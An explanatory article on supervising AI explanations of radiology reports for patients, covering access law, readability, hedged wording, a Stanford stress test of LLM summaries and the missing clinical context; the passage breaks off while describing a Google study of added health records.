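# Clinician supervision of AI that explains imaging results to patients

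## How do imaging results reach patients, and where does AI explain them?

A radiology report is a written account of a scan, prepared by a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) for the clinician who ordered it. In many countries, patients can now read the report themselves on a patient portal, a website or app where a health provider shares records and exchanges messages with patients. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a prompt, can rewrite the report in plain language or answer questions about it. These explanations can help patients who would otherwise have to interpret the jargon alone. They can also contain errors, or match the report and still mislead, and patients usually cannot tell. Clinician supervision means any arrangement in which a clinician checks, corrects or monitors AI explanations, before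 or after patients read them.

### From the scan to the portal

A family doctor might order a CT scan of the abdomen, a set of cross-sectional X-ray images, for a patient with persistent pain. The family doctor, called the ordering clinician, is responsible for acting on the result. A technologist runs the scanner, and a radiologist, who usually doesn't meet the patient, reads the images and dictates the report.

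A radiology report usually opens with the reason for the scan and the technique. The findings section then records what the radiologist saw in each organ, both normal and abnormal, often with measurements. The impression comes last and gives the main conclusions and any follow-up the radiologist recommends. A small abnormality may appear in the findings but not in the impression because the radiologist thinks it unimportant, and an experienced clinician understands the omission. A patient who reads from the top sees every minor abnormality before the conclusions.

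In *Radiology Adjusts to The 21st Century Cures Act*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Mayo Clinic radiologist Nelly Tan suggests that radiologists keep the technical wording in their reports and add their interpretation. For example, a report that mentions a "low density subcentimeter lesion in the liver" could add "likely cyst". Sometimes the radiologist can't offer even a likely interpretation because the finding is indeterminate, meaning that nobody can tell from that scan alone whether it is harmless or harmful. Deciding often takes clinical context, which is what is known about the patient outside the report, such as history, symptoms, earlier scans and treatment plan. The same liver lesion is more worrying in someone with a history of bowel cancer.

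Radiology reports use technical wording because they are written for clinicians (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*). In *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Hardner, 2026), Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, says that a report exists "to help a medical expert take the next step", while the patient mainly wants to know "Am I OK?"

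Alabed and colleagues describe the worry that radiologists who write the report itself for patients might leave out minor findings to avoid queries, or hint at cancer without naming it by recommending referral to a multidisciplinary meeting. This is one reason to leave the clinical report alone and produce a separate explanation for patients.

### What the law says about access

Once the radiologist signs the report, the record system can send it to the family doctor and the patient portal at the same time. US law pushes hospitals to do this. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", which covers practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. Its implementing rule took effect in 2021.

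The federal health IT office, ONC (2021), advises that providers need not publish results proactively but must respond in a timely way once a patient asks for them, and that unnecessary delay could count as information blocking. This is slightly narrower than the duty many accounts describe, which is to release every result immediately. ONC adds that, in practice, a patient may be able to see a result at the same time as the ordering clinician.

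A hospital cannot, as a general policy, hold results back for a few days so that clinicians can look first. ONC (2021) states that the rule's exception for preventing harm does not cover blanket delays on routine results. A clinician can withhold a particular result from a particular patient after judging that this would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety. The fear that a patient will be upset does not by itself meet that standard. ONC also advises that a hospital can probably delay results at the patient's own request.

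In August 2024, the US health department proposed adding broader flexibility for patient preferences to its information-blocking regulations, but in December 2025 it moved to withdraw the proposal. Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*, a law firm analysis, says that the American College of Radiology asked the department to keep it. The department's next rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), amended the certification of health software and left the information-blocking regulations unchanged. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the department had postponed the information-blocking proposals. The access rule therefore still applies, except where state laws delay certain sensitive results.

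A US hospital that wants a clinician to check an AI explanation before the patient reads it will usually have to let the patient see the report without the explanation in the meantime.

Patients in the EU and the UK have a legal right to a copy of their records under the General Data Protection Regulation and its UK version. An organisation normally has a month to answer a request, so this right doesn't guarantee same-day access. How quickly patients see their results depends more on the systems each health service builds. Alabed and colleagues note that UK patients can read radiology reports and other test results on the NHS App.

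### Who reads the report first, and how hard is it to read?

The best figures on timing come from the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system. Until January 2022, it held each imaging report for 36 hours before showing it on the patient portal. It then began releasing reports as soon as they were final. *Patient Access of Their Radiology Reports* (Pollock, Petty and colleagues, 2024) compared the year before the change with the year after, across 1,188,692 outpatient examinations.

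| | With 36-hour delay (2021) | Immediate release (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the patient opened before the ordering clinician | 18.5% | 44.0% |
| Median time from final report to the patient's first look | 45.0 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Reports the patient opened at all | 77.5% | 80.4% |

Immediate release changed when patients read their reports far more than whether they read them. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up limited to reports that patients opened within a day of release. The median time to opening was 1.1 hours for outpatients, 0.4 hours for outpatients under 30, and 2.8 hours for inpatients and emergency patients. The 44% figure has become a standard citation, used by Hardner as recently as August 2026, but it describes one health system in 2022. Hospitals with other release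 policies or faster clinicians may have quite different results.

Pollock and colleagues cite a survey of 8,139 US patients in which 95.7% preferred to get results as soon as they were available, even if the ordering clinician had not yet reviewed them. In another study they cite, 83.8% of 249 ordering practitioners reported more patient calls after their institution stopped delaying the release of results. According to Alabed and colleagues, the Royal College of Radiologists in the UK holds that radiology departments lack the capacity to handle large volumes of patient queries. As a result, patients have their reports for hours or days before they can ask anyone about them.

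The report is hard going for most people. Researchers usually measure this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Alabed and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that original CT reports read at grade 13.4, which is university level, MRI reports at 12.5 and X-ray reports at 12.4. More than 100,000 reports from the University of Pennsylvania had a mean grade of 12.9, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology reports should be shorter and simpler*. The average US adult reads at about an eighth-grade level. In a study of lower-back MRI reports, only one was that easy to read, according to ARRS's *Readability of Lumbar Spine MRI Reports Found Too Difficult for Most Patients*. Reading level also varies by radiologist, with medians from 11.4 to 16.1 across the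 500 reports in *The ethics of simplification*, which averaged several readability formulas.

These scores should be treated with some caution because the formula counts only the length of words and sentences. The sentence "There is a low density subcentimeter lesion in the liver" scores about grade 9.6, almost four grades easier than the average CT report, but many patients would still not know whether to worry. Alabed and colleagues add that abbreviations, numbers and unusual punctuation make the scores unstable for radiology text in particular.

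### Four routes to an AI explanation

AI can explain an imaging report to a patient in several ways, which differ mostly in who can read the explanation before the patient does.

**Clinician-sent drafts.** An LLM inside the hospital's own software drafts an explanation, and a clinician edits and sends it. WBHM's *Lab results confusing?* mentions that Stanford Health Care has an assistant of this kind for test results. The hospital can supervise every message because nothing reaches the patient until a clinician sends it, but this doesn't ensure that clinicians read the drafts closely.

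With **automatic portal text**, the portal shows the AI explanation next to the report without anyone approving it first. RadGPT, a Stanford system that picks out concepts from a finished report, explains each one and suggests follow-up questions, could be used this way. Stanford HAI's *New Large Language Model Helps Patients Understand Their Radiology Reports* (2025) gives an example in which "mild intrasubstance degeneration" in knee cartilage is explained as a cushion that has gone a little flat but still works. The developers took five concepts from each of 30 reports, and five radiologists judged the explanations unlikely to contain hallucinations (content that the source report does not support) or other harmful material. The developers hoped the tool could eventually teach patients directly, but as of June 2025 they had not tested it in a clinical setting.

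Software companies are moving in the same direction, and Panner told Hardner that patient-friendly summaries belong inside the reporting tools that radiologists already use. A hospital can supervise automatic text, though mostly indirectly. It chooses the model and the instructions, decides which kinds of report qualify, and can audit samples afterwards. It can also require a clinician to approve the text before release. There is little evidence from actual use. Alabed and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025, found 38 studies of LLM-simplified reports, and reported that none had evaluated real-world use.

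Patients can have a general chatbot explain their results by copying or uploading the report into it, or by connecting their whole medical record. Panner gave a chatbot the report from one of his own scans, partly to spare his doctor the extra work. It told him that he looked fine in general and that a question or two were worth raising with a doctor.

OpenAI has built a product for people who ask ChatGPT about their health. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and health apps. It opened to a small group of early users and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI described the product as supporting medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In July, OpenAI began rolling it out to US adults on free and paid plans, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT*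 (2026). The company also let ChatGPT draw on connected records in ordinary conversations, with the user's permission, because more than 70% of health conversations in early testing had taken place outside the dedicated space. OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions in January and over 300 million in July.

A connected record can supply some of the clinical context that a pasted report lacks, such as earlier results, but OpenAI warns that the connected information may be incomplete or out of date. More records are likely to be shared this way in the US because of a final privacy rule of November 2026. The rule sets a 15-day deadline for access to records and provides for free transfers to personal health apps (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).

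A poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, gives a rough idea of how many people use chatbots to understand their results. In the previous year, 19% had used AI to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 13% had at some point entered personal medical information into an AI tool. Among those who had used AI for health, 28% (about 9% of all US adults) said a major reason was that test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% said they followed up with a doctor afterwards, so roughly four in ten gave no clinician an obvious chance to correct a bad answer.

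In June, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 20% of adults use chatbots to help understand lab results. A KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. These poll questions don't separate imaging reports from blood tests, so the number of people who paste CT reports into chatbots remains unknown. It is also unclear what happens to these people afterwards. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, judges that we know "next to nothing" about how patients use general chatbots in their care.

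A hospital cannot supervise these conversations as they happen, since it neither chooses the model nor sees the exchange, but it can ask patients to share them afterward. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that Jordan Dale, chief medical information officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, encourages patients to use ChatGPT Health and then show him the chat. Dale worries that the answers go wrong when patients leave out context. He can review a conversation only if the patient brings it to him.

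**AI that reads the images.** A model can also interpret the scan itself, without a radiologist's report. In June 2025 Stanford HAI considered accurate interpretation of raw scans still some way off, but that view has quickly become outdated. In July 2026 the company HOPPR introduced a model that processes three-dimensional chest CT scans. A hospital that buys such a system can have radiologists check its output, but it can't do so when patients upload their own images to a chatbot. The AI may then misread the scan as well as explain it badly, and the patient may have no expert report to compare it with. The main subject here is AI that explains a radiologist's report, through clinician-sent drafts, automatic portal text or patients' own chatbots.

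## Why are uncertain findings easily distorted when AI rewrites them?

A radiologist who reports an indeterminate finding has to tell the ordering clinician how likely it is to be serious and what to do next, often in only a few words. In "indeterminate 8 mm nodule, recommend CT in 3 months", the word "indeterminate" conveys the likelihood and the last five words give the next step. An AI explanation can correctly identify the nodule, its size and its location, and still mislead the patient by changing one of those words.

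### How radiologists put doubt into words

Many findings are neither certainly present nor certainly absent, and radiologists have many phrases for describing them. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, lists "possible", "borderline", "equivocal", "suspicious for", "no definite" and "no evidence of", among others. A radiologist who writes "no evidence of cancer" is describing what the scan showed, but a patient could easily take it to mean "no cancer".

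Doctors call this kind of language hedging, usually as a criticism. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) distinguishes it from honest uncertainty, which he thinks radiologists should spell out, and quotes a definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". The two can be worded identically. According to *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, radiologists hedge because they are unsure, but also because they fear legal trouble or want to soften bad news. "Cannot exclude malignancy" might therefore reflect real concern about cancer in one report and little more than legal caution in another. A clinician who knows the radiologist may be able to tell which, or can phone and ask, but an LLM has only the text.

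Even doctors disagree on how strong these phrases are. *Communication in radiology* describes a study by Khorasani and colleagues in which radiologists and referring physicians ranked 15 terms from most to least certain, with poor agreement. To address this problem, Memorial Sloan Kettering, a US cancer centre, introduced a standard list of certainty terms over five years, and its doctors broadly accepted it. McCoubrie notes that such lists are still not widely used.

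Khorasani's comparison didn't include patients, and similar rankings by patients are hard to find. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of international guidelines, found that the guidelines concentrate on technical detail and structure. They rarely consider many of the preferences that referring clinicians and patients have expressed, which may lead to confusion and anxiety, according to the review. So when an LLM puts a hedging phrase into plain language, it has to choose words that imply a particular degree of certainty, even though doctors disagree about how much certainty the original phrase conveys and nobody knows much about how patients would have read it.

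Recommendations for next steps are also easily distorted. McCoubrie cites advice that radiologists should keep direct recommendations for clear-cut and emergency findings, and otherwise write "suggest" or "may consider" to leave the referring doctor room to decide. This wording is partly a courtesy between professionals, but when an AI explanation turns it into "you may want to consider another scan", the scan sounds optional to the patient.

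Soft wording seems to matter even when the reader is a doctor. McCoubrie reports that referrers are more likely to follow a recommendation in absolute terms than a conditional one, and that they don't follow radiologists' recommendations in 20–50% of cases. Follow-up after lung cancer screening is also often missed. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* cites a US cohort in which overall adherence to the recommended follow-up after a positive scan was 42.6%, and only 30% in the least worrying group. An explanation that plays down the next scan would make missed follow-up more likely.

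### The same word can mean different risks

Two scales from the American College of Radiology (ACR), BI-RADS for breast imaging and Lung-RADS for CT scans that screen for lung cancer, remove some of the guesswork. Both sort findings into numbered categories, each with a recommended action. The table gives the middle categories, from ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) and *Lung-RADS 2022*. *Lung-RADS 2022* was still the most recent version in February 2026, according to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, a paper on Australia's screening programme. *Lung-RADS 2022* gives no probabilities, so the Lung-RADS percentages come from the previous edition, *Lung-RADS Version 1.1 Assessment Categories* (2019).

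| Category | Label | Chance of cancer | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Mammogram in 6 months, or continued surveillance |
| BI-RADS 4A | Suspicious (low suspicion) | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| BI-RADS 4B | Suspicious (moderate suspicion) | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| BI-RADS 4C | Suspicious (high suspicion) | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
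| Lung-RADS 3 | Probably benign | 1–2% (2019) | Low-dose CT in 6 months |
| Lung-RADS 4A | Suspicious | 5–15% (2019) | Low-dose CT in 3 months, possibly a PET/CT scan |
| Lung-RADS 4B | Very suspicious | Over 15% (2019) | Depends on the case: further CT, PET/CT, biopsy or referral |

These categories are common. ACR estimates that the three Lung-RADS categories in the table account for about 15% of people screened.

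A scale only helps if the explanation keeps the details. US rules require every mammography report to state its category in words, and ACR's *Mammography FAQ* (2024) explains that radiologists may add 4A, 4B or 4C but can't use them in place of "Suspicious". That word covers any chance of cancer from just over 2% to just under 95%. If an AI explanation drops "4A" as jargon, the patient can't tell that the chance is 10% or less. In one centre's records, about 8.8% of 1,083 biopsied 4A findings were malignant, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

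"Suspicious" means something different again in Lung-RADS, where a 4A result usually leads to another scan in three months rather than a biopsy. The ACR has also changed which category has the label. In 2019, 4B was "Suspicious" and 4A was "Probably suspicious". An LLM trained on documents from both periods could associate the word with the wrong risk or next step.

The percentages attached to imaging categories vary between groups of patients. *Lung Cancer Diagnosis Rates in Early Detection Programs in the Mississippi Delta* (2026) reports that doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 5.8% of screened patients in category 3, 14.4% in 4A and 36.3% in 4B. The category 3 figure is nearly three times the top of the ACR's 2019 range. For breast imaging, *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new edition extends categories 4A, 4B and 4C to MRI. In the MRI studies it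 cites, between 2.5% and 14.2% of 4A findings with a biopsy recommendation were malignant, so the rates in some groups of patients fell outside the official range. An AI explanation that adds a precise percentage to a category may give the patient a number that doesn't fit the local population, and the patient's own history can shift the probability further.

### One nodule, three rewrites

An invented example shows how little has to change. Suppose that someone has a first lung screening scan and the radiologist writes:

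> 8 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, indeterminate. Cannot exclude malignancy. Recommend low-dose CT in 3 months.

This fits the current Lung-RADS table, which assigns category 4A to a solid nodule of 8 mm to under 15 mm on a first scan. In the three possible AI explanations below, bold type marks wording that changes the meaning.

| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Falsely reassuring | The scan found a **tiny** solid spot, about 8 mm across, in the upper part of your right lung. It is **probably harmless**. You **may want to consider** another low-dose CT scan in **a few** months. |
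| Falsely alarming | The scan found a solid **tumour**, about 8 mm across, in the upper part of your right lung. It **may well be** cancer. You **urgently need** another low-dose CT scan in 3 months **to see whether it has spread**. |
| Faithful | The scan found a solid spot, about 8 mm across, in the upper part of your right lung. This scan can't show whether it is harmless, and it could be cancer. The radiologist recommends another low-dose CT scan in 3 months. |

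In the reassuring version, "tiny" is a judgement the radiologist didn't make. "May want to consider" turns a recommendation into an option, and "a few months" removes the date.

"Probably harmless" is harder to judge because it is likely to be true. In the Mississippi cohort, about 86% of screened patients in category 4A had no lung cancer diagnosis. But the radiologist didn't write it, and ACR uses "probably benign" for category 3, where the next scan is six months away. The rewrite in effect describes a 4A finding as category 3, and a patient who reads it might reasonably wonder why the follow-up is so soon.

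The alarming version replaces "nodule" with "tumour", which many patients would read as cancer even though some tumours are benign. "May well be" makes cancer sound likely, when the radiologist said only that the scan couldn't rule it out. "Urgently" doesn't fit a three-month wait. The reason given for the next scan, "to see whether it has spread", implies the patient has cancer.

Both bad versions correctly report the nodule, its size, its location and the type of follow-up scan, so a reviewer who checked only those facts would approve both versions.

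The faithful version is not very comforting. A doctor might add that most such nodules turn out not to be cancer, and that the next scan will show whether this one has grown. Both additions could help the patient, but neither is in the report, and the first depends on why the patient had the scan. Lung-RADS applies only to screening. If the nodule had been found by chance on a scan for something else, it would be more relevant to cite another figure from the Mississippi study, in which doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 3.9% of patients with incidental nodules of 6 to 15 mm. An LLM that adds reassurance has to account for details such as the reason for the scan, but without any reassurance the patient may worry more than necessary.

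### The Stanford stress test

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how often LLMs lose these small words. The Stanford University team changed words in real radiology reports, had LLMs summarise the original and altered versions for patients, and checked whether the summaries changed too. If "mild" becomes "severe" in the report and the two summaries describe the problem in the same way, the LLM has lost the word.

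The resulting rates apply only to deliberately altered reports. Error rates in ordinary use have to come from studies of unaltered reports. Some alterations were realistic, such as changing "substantial" to "small". Others were meant to imitate dictation mistakes or worst cases, such as swapping "embolus" (a blockage, usually a blood clot) for "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung), and could produce a report that made little medical sense.

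The team prepared altered versions of 13,801 reports from three public collections: 5,125 on abdominal CT scans, 3,676 on chest CT scans and 5,000 on MRI scans of the brain, spine, breast and other areas. They used only each report's impression, and for MRI they chose the reports with the longest impressions.

To make the changes, the team built a dictionary of 247 terms with 985 possible replacements, and a radiologist checked it. The dictionary had 63 descriptors (words such as "mild"), 57 names of diseases and 47 parts of the body, but only nine terms for certainty. The rest were locations, findings and types of scan. The team altered measurements separately. The lightest edit swapped one term, and the heavier ones swapped up to four or up to sixteen. In a separate test, the team deleted either one or up to three of the most information-dense points from the impression.

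They then sampled 300 reports, 100 from each collection, and ran every combination of six LLMs, two prompts and five kinds of edit on each report, producing 18,000 comparisons between an original and an altered summary. The LLMs were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MedGemma (Google's medical model), Llama 3.3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They were run between June and October 2025, so the results don't cover any model released in 2026.

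The 36,000 summaries were too many to read by hand, so the team used GPT-5 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another. GPT-5 first extracted each finding from the reports with its location, severity and certainty, which it rated on a five-level scale from "no evidence" to "confirmed". Then, for each altered report, it scored whether the summary kept the unaltered facts, reflected the edits, preserved the degree of certainty and avoided hallucinations.

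In one case, the original report described mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with no evidence of inflammation. The team changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". The patient summary received full marks after describing the thickening as severe and stating that inflammation "cannot be ruled out".

To check GPT-5's judgments, two trainee radiologists rated 105 summaries using the same criteria. Paschali and colleagues measured agreement with the macro-F1 score, which averages performance across the possible answers and equals 1 when two raters always agree. The scores were 0.55 and 0.56 between GPT-5 and each radiologist, and 0.53 between the two radiologists.

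The paper presents this as evidence that the judge is comparable to a radiologist. That is fair, but the standard is low. On whether a summary contained a hallucination, the radiologists scored 0.46 against each other, about what two raters would score by answering a yes-or-no question at random (0.4 to 0.5). They agreed more, at about 0.6, on whether a summary reflected the edits.

The results also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-5 rated Qwen 3 as one of the two least faithful models, but MedGemma ranked it among the best three and itself first. The pattern by type of word was more consistent, as summaries lost disease names less often than descriptors, anatomy or certainty terms with either judge. The ordering in the next table is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

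**Which words get lost**

The table shows how often GPT-5 judged that a summary failed to reflect a changed word, for the two models it rated most faithful.

| Word changed in the report | Number of changes | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy terms | 1,048 | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty terms | 382 | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors (all) | 1,558 | 21.2% | 23.6% |
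| "Suspicious" | 46 | 52.2% | 58.7% |
| "Substantial" | 228 | 23.7% | 26.8% |
| "Adjacent" | 78 | 26.9% | 32.1% |
| Names of diseases | 1,256 | 8.1% | 11.7% |

GPT-5-mini missed changes to certainty terms almost three times as often as changes to disease names. A patient reading an AI summary would usually learn which disease the radiologist suspected, but would be less likely to learn how sure the radiologist was.

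"Suspicious" had the worst result of the words in the table, although it is an official category label in both BI-RADS and Lung-RADS. The team classed it as a descriptor, so the 22.3% figure for certainty terms excludes it. Its 52.2% figure comes from only 46 cases, so the data are consistent with anything from about 38% to 66%.

Some of the misses may also be judging errors. The team counted a miss whenever the judge's list of differences between the two summaries left out a changed word, even if the summary did reflect the change.

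A summary can leave out an important word without saying anything obviously wrong. In one chest CT report, the team changed the description of enlarged lymph nodes from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", which is true of both versions. The judge scored the summary as factually faithful, but the patient couldn't tell from it that the enlargement was now severe.

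Overall, GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the word changes in about 40% of cases and partly reflected them in another 42–43%. They reflected deletions of whole points from the impression more often, 87–90% of the time, plausibly because a missing paragraph is easier to detect than a changed adjective.

One prompt asked only for a patient-friendly summary. The other gave detailed instructions, including to avoid "unnecessarily alarming language" and to be "honest but reassuring where appropriate". Averaged across all six models, the choice of prompt made no significant difference to how well summaries preserved certainty or how often they contained hallucinations, even though the detailed instructions might seem likely to encourage false reassurance. The detailed prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserve certainty somewhat better but made Qwen 3 worse on every measure.

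Prompts may still matter. Neither prompt included instructions to keep certainty words intact or to repeat the recommended follow-up exactly, which are the obvious ones for a hospital to try.

When words in the reports were changed, GPT-5 found hallucinations in 28–30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries, 35–36% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and over 60% of those from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. The rate rose with the number of altered words. Across the six models, the odds of a hallucination were 1.86 times as high with the heaviest edits as with a single swap. This is another reason not to apply these rates to unaltered reports.

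GPT-5, the judge, may also have missed some hallucinations. The two radiologists scored 105 summaries, all written by GPT-5-mini. In 66 of them (63%), at least two of the three raters (the radiologists and GPT-5) found a hallucination. That is about twice the rate that GPT-5 alone had found for the same model and prompt after word changes, though the samples were different.

The team sorted the 100 hallucinations in those 66 summaries by type:

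| Type of addition | Number |
|---|---|
| Follow-up advice that the report didn't support | 45 |
| Added reasoning | 15 |
| Added words of confidence or doubt | 12 |
| Added details | 11 |
| Invented descriptors | 9 |
| Invented locations | 6 |
| Invented diseases | 2 |
| Invented anatomy | 0 |

Most of the details that LLMs added (57 of 100) were follow-up advice or wording about how sure the radiologist was. The LLMs rarely invented a disease.

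Many of these additions may be harmless. The definition covered any finding, description or recommendation that wasn't in the impression, so "ask your doctor whether you need more tests" could count, and so could telling the patient with the lung nodule that the next scan will show whether it has grown. The study didn't grade the additions by potential harm, though an invented recommendation for a biopsy is more serious than a suggestion to call the doctor.

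Paschali and colleagues suggest two ways to use these results, though they tested neither. An automatic check could send a summary to a human reviewer when a word for severity or location has been left out, and quality control could focus on added recommendations and explanations.

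## What does an AI explanation miss when it sees only the report?

An LLM could keep every certainty word in a report and still give the patient the wrong idea, because what a finding means depends partly on facts that aren't in the report. In the Stanford stress test, Paschali and colleagues gave the LLMs only the impression, but their detailed prompt asked for a summary "highlighting what these findings mean for the patient". The LLMs had no information about whether the patient smoked, had been treated for cancer, or was seeing a specialist the next day. That may be one reason the summaries added so much unsupported follow-up advice.

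### What the report leaves out

The table lists six kinds of clinical context that a report often lacks, with an example of how each can change what a result means.

| Missing context | How it can change the meaning |
|---|---|
| Earlier scans | A lung nodule that hasn't grown in years is much less worrying than a new one of the same size. |
| Cancer history | A small spot in a bone is often harmless, but in someone treated for breast cancer it could mean that the cancer has spread. |
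| Symptoms | Bulging discs are common in people with no back pain. In someone who has just lost control of their bladder, one may need emergency surgery. |
| Reason for the scan | "No fracture" is good news after a fall. It settles much less if the doctor wanted to explain months of bone pain. |
| Other test results | A hazy patch in the lung suggests pneumonia in someone with a fever and a high white cell count. Without those, the doctor will think harder about other causes. |
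| Treatment plan | A report may recommend another scan of a mass that a surgeon has already arranged to remove. |

Reports include some clinical context. Most open with the reason for the scan, and radiologists usually look at earlier images. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, from South Africa, 95.8% of radiologists said they compared new scans with old ones where they could. An LLM given the full report may therefore get a comparison such as "unchanged since 2023", which may be missing if it gets only the impression.

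### What the radiologist knows and what the ordering clinician knows

Radiologists themselves often know little about the patient. The request form is usually their only communication with the ordering clinician, according to *Study of Missing Clinical Details in Computed Tomography Radiology Request Forms*, and clinicians often fill it in badly. In *Audit of Radiology Request Form for Completion and Usefulness of Clinical History*, Jimah (2021) reviewed 500 consecutive forms at a teaching hospital in Ghana and found none completed in full. In the South African survey, 72% of radiologists were dissatisfied with the histories they received. Radiologists may know more at hospitals with good shared electronic records, where they can look up what the form omits. McCoubrie describes radiologists searching old scans, pathology results and other records to work out what the clinician wants to know.

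A patient's history probably matters more for deciding what an abnormality means for that patient, and what to do about it, than for reading the images. Radiologists may read images nearly as well without the history. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without clinical information, then read them again five months later with it. Their average accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. The study was small, used plain X-rays, and tested only whether the radiologists read the images correctly.

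The ordering clinician has usually talked to and examined the patient, can see test results that arrived after the scan, and knows which treatments are realistic. McCoubrie notes that ordering clinicians sometimes don't follow a radiologist's advice because new clinical information has changed the interpretation. This difference in knowledge also matters when a hospital chooses who reviews AI explanations.

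The recommendation in a radiology report can differ from what the patient's doctors decide. *Imaging-Based Disease Assessment and Management Recommendations*, a study of sarcoma (a cancer of bone or soft tissue), compared 283 radiology reports with the decisions of a tumour board, where specialists from several fields discuss each patient. Only 97 of the reports made a recommendation, and it matched the board's in 36% of those cases. In the same 97 cases, radiologists suggested early follow-up or more imaging more often than the board did (46.4% against 21.7%), and a biopsy or a referral for surgery, radiation or a similar procedure less often (12.4% against 34%). Even an AI explanation perfectly faithful to the report would have left some of these patients expecting another scan when their doctors were about to propose a biopsy. The gap is likely to be smaller for routine scans, because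 sarcoma is rare and complicated, and the board had more expertise as well as more information.

Radiologists use the stock phrase "clinical correlation recommended" for results they can't interpret without more context. They are asking the ordering clinician to check whether the finding fits the patient's symptoms, examination and other tests. If a CT scan shows a thickened bowel wall, the doctor might ask about diarrhoea, press on the abdomen and order blood tests for inflammation. McCoubrie says a clear clinical history lets radiologists hedge less, so the phrase can also mean that the radiologist was told too little about the patient.

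Patients can't carry out this instruction. They can describe their symptoms, but they can't examine themselves properly or judge whether all the evidence fits together. An AI explanation can accurately say "your doctor needs to compare this with your symptoms and other tests", but that only tells the patient who has to act, not what the finding means. Saying "check whether this matches your symptoms" would be worse, because it gives the patient the clinician's job.

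### The same finding in two patients

A short calculation shows why one explanation can't suit everyone. Doctors can combine what they knew before a test with the test result using a form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The prior odds are the odds of cancer before the scan, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a scan feature is in people with cancer than in people without it.

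Suppose, using invented figures, two people have the same feature on a scan, with a likelihood ratio of 3 for cancer. One is young, has never smoked, and had a 1% chance of cancer before the scan. The other is an older smoker who has had cancer before and had a 20% chance.

| | Younger non-smoker | Older smoker with past cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer before the scan | 1% | 20% |
| Prior odds | 0.0101 | 0.25 |
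| Posterior odds (prior odds × 3) | 0.0303 | 0.75 |
| Chance of cancer after the scan | about 3% | about 43% |

A feature found in 60% of people with cancer and 20% of people without it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Among 1,000 people like the non-smoker, 10 have cancer. The feature appears in 6 of them and in 198 of the 990 without cancer, so 6 of the 204 people with the feature have cancer. Among 1,000 people like the smoker, 120 of the 280 with the feature have cancer.

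The radiologist could describe both scans in identical words. "This is probably harmless" would be true for both patients, since even the smoker has a 57% chance of not having cancer, but it would badly mislead the smoker. "There is a serious chance that this is cancer" would be fair to the smoker but would needlessly frighten the non-smoker. An LLM that sees only the report can avoid both mistakes by not mentioning the odds, but the odds are often what the patient most wants to know.

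Giving the LLM the patient's history doesn't entirely solve the problem. If the radiologist wrote "suspicious" partly because of an earlier cancer, an LLM that raises its risk estimate because of the same cancer will count it twice. Reports rarely make clear how much the history influenced the wording.

### Does adding the patient's records help?

The largest test of added records covers health questions in general. In the Google study *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 2,257 questions from web searches, chatbot conversations and patients' calls to their care teams. They paired each question with a plausible record from a pool of 1,945 real, de-identified records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question three times: with no record; with a summary of the person's age, sex, conditions and medications, averaging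 269 words; and with the full clinical notes, averaging almost 13,000 words.

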